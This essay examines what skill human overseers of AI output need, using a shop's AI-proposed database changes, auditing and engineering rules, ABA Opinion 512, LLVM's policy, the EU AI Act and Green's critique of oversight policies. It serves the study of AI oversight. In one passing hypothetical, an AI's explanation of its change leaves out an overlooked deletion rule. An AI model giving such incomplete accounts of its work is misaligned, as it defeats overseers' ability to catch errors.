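Whether she can act on a reason also depends on her circumstances. Fischer and Ravizza describe a man who sees a child drowning and can't be bothered to help. He doesn't know that sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. They conclude that he may be responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. Similarly, if the shop's managers would have run the change whatever the engineer said, she may be to blame for approving it carelessly but not for the lost orders.

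On this account, an overseer must be able to recognize reasons to reject an output and be able to block it. It isn't obvious that she must also be able to produce a better one.

### Editors, judges and managers of specialists

People already answer for a lot of work they couldn't have done. An editor may send back a novel because the ending makes no sense, though she couldn't write one herself. A judge with no surgical training decides whether a surgeon was negligent. A hospital director answers for departments whose specialities she never studied.

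We don't treat people who sign off on work as less responsible for it because they lack the skill to do it themselves. If responsibility required that skill, an editor who published a libellous book could excuse herself by saying she can't write books, and nobody could answer for a whole airliner, since no one can do all the work of building one.

But all of these people have help. The judge hears expert witnesses from both sides, and she answers for the verdict, not the operation. The editor can ask a libel lawyer to read the manuscript. The head of the hospital manages surgeons who answer for their own operations. The shop's engineer may have no opposing expert, and the AI can't share the blame. So these examples are good evidence that a person can be responsible without generative skill, but they don't show that an overseer working alone would have enough evaluative skill.

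### Telling a poor choice from a forced one

Suppose the AI proposes to close the shop for six hours on a Saturday while it merges duplicate customer records, and explains that nobody else can use the database during the merge. Anyone can see that closing the shop is bad, but this is a good reason to reject the plan only if the shop could avoid closing.

An engineer who has written such changes may know that she could merge the records a few hundred at a time while customers go on buying. A reviewer who has never written one may not know this, so she can't tell whether the AI chose poorly or had no alternative. She will approve needless damage if she accepts every explanation of this kind, and block necessary work if she rejects them all. This is the best argument that responsibility requires generative skill, because "there was a better way" is among the most common reasons for rejecting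 work.

But a reviewer can know that an alternative exists without being able to carry it out. She could have heard about merging in small batches from a colleague, or could ask a second AI for other plans. She would then have to compare the plans, which takes evaluative skill, and she might still miss a good plan that nobody had suggested.

The argument works better when the output is itself an answer or a decision, because anyone who can name a better alternative has then produced it. A doctor who realises that a rash is measles and not an allergy has made the diagnosis, and a chess player who sees a better move has found it. Even then, a doctor could reject the AI's diagnosis because it doesn't explain the patient's fever, without knowing what does.

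Responsibility therefore requires the ability to produce the work oneself only in fairly special cases. In these cases, the overseer must answer for choosing the best option, not just an acceptable one. She must also think of the alternatives herself, and the work must be of a kind where thinking of an alternative amounts to producing it.

### Relying on work one hasn't judged

A doctor who prescribes a drug because of a blood test hasn't judged the laboratory's work and probably couldn't do that work herself. If the laboratory mixes up two samples, we usually don't blame her. She acted responsibly if she had good grounds to trust the laboratory and would have questioned a result that didn't fit her patient. Perhaps an overseer could rely on an AI in the same way.

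Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue, mainly with soldiers in mind, that people can responsibly use a system whose workings they can't see if they have good character, good judgement and "minimal sufficient knowledge" of what the system does. In one of their examples, a system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human who watches the video sees that there is no weapon. In another, a system correctly identifies enemy soldiers but doesn't account for moral reasons not to attack them. An overseer needs moral judgement to notice those reasons, not skill at identifying targets.

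Wood and Rebera's example of the unarmed person works because anyone can recognise a weapon, whereas few people can recognise a missing step in thirty lines of code. They also think that the abilities that make a good overseer can't be written down as rules, and that many can't be measured. This may be true of moral judgement, but an employer would then have little way to tell whether an overseer has enough of it.

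The overseer also needs evidence to rely on the AI. Suppose a specialist checks 200 of the AI's past changes and finds no serious faults. The true rate of serious faults could still be as high as about 1.5% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or 15 a year in a shop that makes 1,000 changes annually. That may be acceptable if each fault takes an hour to undo, but not if each erases several years of orders. The overseer can make this decision without reading any code, but only because somebody with evaluative skill checked the 200 changes.

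If she then approves change number 201 without reading it, she is responsible for the decision to trust the AI, as the doctor is for trusting the laboratory. Her signature provides no evidence about that particular change, so the shop would be wrong to count it as a second check.

### When rejecting the output isn't enough

Someone whose duties include taking over from the AI needs to be able to produce the output themselves, because taking over means doing the work. This would be true even if judging and producing were unrelated skills.

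Whether an overseer has this duty depends partly on what happens if she rejects the output. The shop can tolerate duplicate customer records for another week, so the engineer can reject a bad change without replacing it immediately. A pilot who notices that the autopilot is flying towards a mountain has to take over, which she can't do unless she can fly the aircraft herself.

Gaube and colleagues list what people need to intervene, including permission, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and the skill to carry out the intervention. Stopping the system or reporting a problem may take little skill, but whoever then takes over has to arrive before the harm is done.

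### Auditors and ISA 620

Auditors regularly sign opinions that depend on work they can't do. A mining company's accounts, for example, may depend on a geologist's estimate of how much ore is in the ground. The international standard ISA 620 governs how auditors use such work. The board that issues it, the IAASB (2026), defines an auditor's expert as "an individual or organization" with expertise outside accounting and auditing, whose work helps the auditor obtain evidence.

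The Australian version of ISA 620, the AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 620 Using the Work of an Auditor's Expert* (2009), requires the auditor to evaluate whether the expert is competent, capable and objective. The auditor must also understand the expert's field well enough to decide what the expert should do and whether the result is adequate. The AUASB says the standard conforms with ISA 620.

Under ISA 620, the auditor remains solely responsible for her opinion, even though she isn't expected to estimate the ore herself. She has to consider whether the geologist's conclusions are reasonable and fit her other evidence, whether the methods and assumptions make sense, and whether important data are complete and accurate. She can learn about the field through training, from earlier audits or by talking to the expert. The standard therefore requires a modest amount of what Collins and Evans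 call interactional expertise. The British version, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 620* (2019), has two paragraphs of guidance on understanding the field and nine on evaluating the work.

Of these professional rules, ISA 620 is closest to what an AI overseer does, since it covers judging both the source and the work. It doesn't transfer directly, because an AI system is neither an individual nor an organisation and has no professional body to discipline it. Learning the field from the expert is also risky if the expert is an AI. If a reviewer asks the AI to explain its database change, the explanation may leave out the deletion rule that the AI overlooked.

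### Engineers and responsible charge

American states license professional engineers, who put their seals on designs for things like bridges and water systems. The details vary, but most states follow model rules from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying. Under these rules, an engineer may not seal a design in a subject outside her competence, or one that wasn't prepared under her "responsible charge", meaning her direct control and personal supervision.

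The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that reviewing finished drawings without taking part in the design is not responsible charge. By that standard, an engineer who received a complete design from an AI and found every fault in it still couldn't properly seal it. One justification is that a finished drawing may not reveal a bad early decision, such as a wrong assumption about the soil under a bridge.

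An engineer in responsible charge doesn't have to do all the work herself, and her staff can make the calculations and drawings under her direction. But to get a licence she normally needs an engineering degree, several years of supervised experience and passes in two examinations, so the rules ensure that she could once do work of the same general kind.

Florida's rules also require the engineer to be able to answer questions about the project's engineering decisions in enough detail to leave little doubt of her proficiency. These questions may cover the costs of alternative solutions, so an engineer who couldn't tell a poor choice from one forced by constraints would probably fail.

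In a 2024 case, the society's ethics board considered an engineer who had given AI-drafted plans only a cursory review. The plans lacked safety features that local regulations required. The board found that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge, though it did not object to the drafting tool in itself.

### Lawyers and Formal Opinion 512

In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, its first major guidance on generative AI. LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024) reports that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their particular tool can and can't do, but needn't become experts in the technology. Foley & Lardner's *ABA Says Lawyers Must Understand AI* adds that they can draw on other people's expertise and should keep up as the technology changes.

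This is a low standard for knowledge of AI, but it comes on top of the ordinary duty to be competent in law. The two kinds of competence help catch different errors. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Anyone who knew that ChatGPT sometimes invents cases could have caught this error by looking up the citations, but it takes legal skill to notice that a genuine case doesn't support the argument.

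The ABA also accepts reasonable reliance on AI, with the amount of checking a lawyer must do depending on the tool and the task. If she has tested a tool on some of a client's contracts and found its summaries accurate, she might not need to read the rest herself. But she must not leave work that calls for her professional judgement to the AI alone. The ABA's opinion is advisory, since state authorities discipline lawyers, but it shows that a profession can accept sampling for some tasks and still require individual judgement for others.

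### LLVM and AI-written code

LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for building compilers, lets people submit AI-written code. Contributors must read and review everything the AI wrote before asking anyone else to. They remain "fully accountable" for it and should be able to answer questions about it during review. The project also strongly recommends that they describe the change in their own words, including the reasons for it and anything they are unsure about.

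The contributor therefore has to understand and explain the code but doesn't have to be able to write it. Explaining the code is a useful test because it is much harder to fake than a claim to have read it. LLVM discourages the obvious way to fake an explanation, which is to pass the reviewers' comments back to the AI.

LLVM is stricter about tasks labelled "good first issue", where it forbids AI tools altogether. These tasks are meant to teach newcomers about the code, and LLVM considers automating them a waste of that opportunity. The project thus tries to ensure that newcomers write some code themselves, even though it allows experienced people to submit code they didn't write.

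These rules also protect the project's maintainers, who decide which contributions to accept. AI makes code quick to produce but leaves maintainers with as much reviewing as before, so LLVM asks that each contribution be worth more than the time it takes to review. One of its examples of a good contribution came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a change to a program preserves its behavior.

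Commenting on LLVM's draft in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, Kant (2025) described QEMU's policy as "much stricter". QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, generally refuses AI-written code, mainly because contributors may not have the legal right to submit it, so we can't learn much from its policy about the skill that reviewers need.

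| Rule | Doing | Understanding | Explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISA 620 | Not required | Enough of the expert's field to evaluate the work | No separate test |
| Responsible charge | Past practice, and control of the design decisions | Competence in the subject | Required in Florida |
| Opinion 512 | Legal competence, and personal judgement where the task calls for it | A reasonable understanding of the AI tool | To clients, when they need to know about the use of AI |
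| LLVM's policy | Only on tasks meant for newcomers | Everything submitted | Answers to reviewers' questions |

All four rules require the person who signs to understand the work, but none requires them to have produced it. The engineering rule comes closest to requiring that. LLVM shows how an organisation can ask for an explanation without asking for a licence. The existence of these rules isn't evidence that the people who follow them catch enough errors.

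### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act sets oversight duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess loan applicants or filter job applications. Under European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides such a system must make it possible for the people who oversee it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
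- stay aware that they may rely on it too much (automation bias);
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Nothing on the list requires a loan officer to be able to assess an application without the system. But if she overrides a refusal, she has in effect made the lending decision herself. The Act gives her the power to do this but doesn't require her to do it well.

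While Article 14 mostly concerns the design of systems, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. It doesn't define competence. The Act's own explanation, in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*, mentions "an adequate level of AI literacy" but no skill in the work itself. A loan officer could know a lot about AI without knowing how to read a household budget. The "necessary" competence could include that skill, but the bank has to work out whether it does.

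A law that the European Union adopted in July 2026 changed the Act's duty on AI literacy. Organisations must take steps to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. Article 26's separate competence requirement still applies. Gan and Gan point out that the Act also doesn't specify how overseers should keep their competence once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify it.

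Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. Before anyone acts on an identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second check adds less protection than it seems to if both people tend to trust the system in the same cases.

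These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the new law postponed them:

| Date | What has to comply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Systems for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Systems that fall under existing product-safety laws, such as safety components of lifts |
| 2 August 2030 | Older systems intended for use by public authorities |

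A system already in use when the Act's rules for it take effect is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. This exemption does not cover systems intended for public authorities. A private employer could therefore keep using an older hiring system for years without the Act requiring a competent overseer. The Act also provides for Commission guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and these could define competence more precisely.

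### Green's survey of 41 policies

Legal duties of oversight may do harm if people can't carry them out. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies on how governments use algorithms to make or support decisions. Some restricted decisions made solely by a computer, some emphasised that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful".

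Green argues that these policies have two flaws. Research suggests that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, because they often follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. The policies also make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about an algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews its advice, and blame that official when something goes wrong. Requiring review then gives false assurance and protects the agency and the company that sold the algorithm.

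The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad if it covers every task. Very experienced radiologists, for example, resisted wrong advice much better than beginners, though far from perfectly. But Green can object to the policies without making that claim, because they assume people can do the job and don't require anyone to check that assumption. The AI Act is more specific than many of the rules he surveyed, since it mentions automation bias and requires competence, but an overseer who knows about automation bias may still show it.

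Hiring more skilled overseers would therefore not fully address Green's concerns. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency adopted the system.

### Showing that oversight works

Recent frameworks for oversight incorporate much of Green's criticism. Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers need self-control and suitable intentions as well as understanding and the power to intervene. A skilled engineer who is exhausted, or whose bonus depends on approving quickly, might therefore fail to oversee effectively. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people have responsibility but not the means to prevent harm. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe rather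 than by whether a person was present.

They also offer a template for recording who monitors a system, what that person can see and do, and who decides when to intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that each of two official overseers might leave the responsibility to the other. Finding this before anyone is hurt is useful, and it is a reason for caution about rules that simply require two people. But a completed template only describes oversight, and a bank could fill one in well and still have overseers who miss most of the errors.

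*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes two ways regulators could check oversight. They could use checklists, which are cheap but may lead them to certify oversight that doesn't work, or they could test overseers in realistic conditions, which costs more and has to be repeated for each setting. Gan and Gan want reviewers to take regular unaided tests, and warn that counting training hours or human clicks doesn't show that anyone has the skill.

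A test of this kind would require evaluative skill directly, whatever the overseer's training. The shop could let people sign off only if they had passed a test of finding planted faults. It would have to set the pass mark according to the harm a missed fault could do, and separately test whether the person could take over the work.

The newer frameworks mostly describe how to make oversight effective, while Green puts more weight on whether an agency should use the algorithm at all. This difference matters most when nobody passes the test. The shop could then restrict the AI to easily reversible changes or stop using it for this work, but having the highest-scoring candidate sign off wouldn't make the AI safe.
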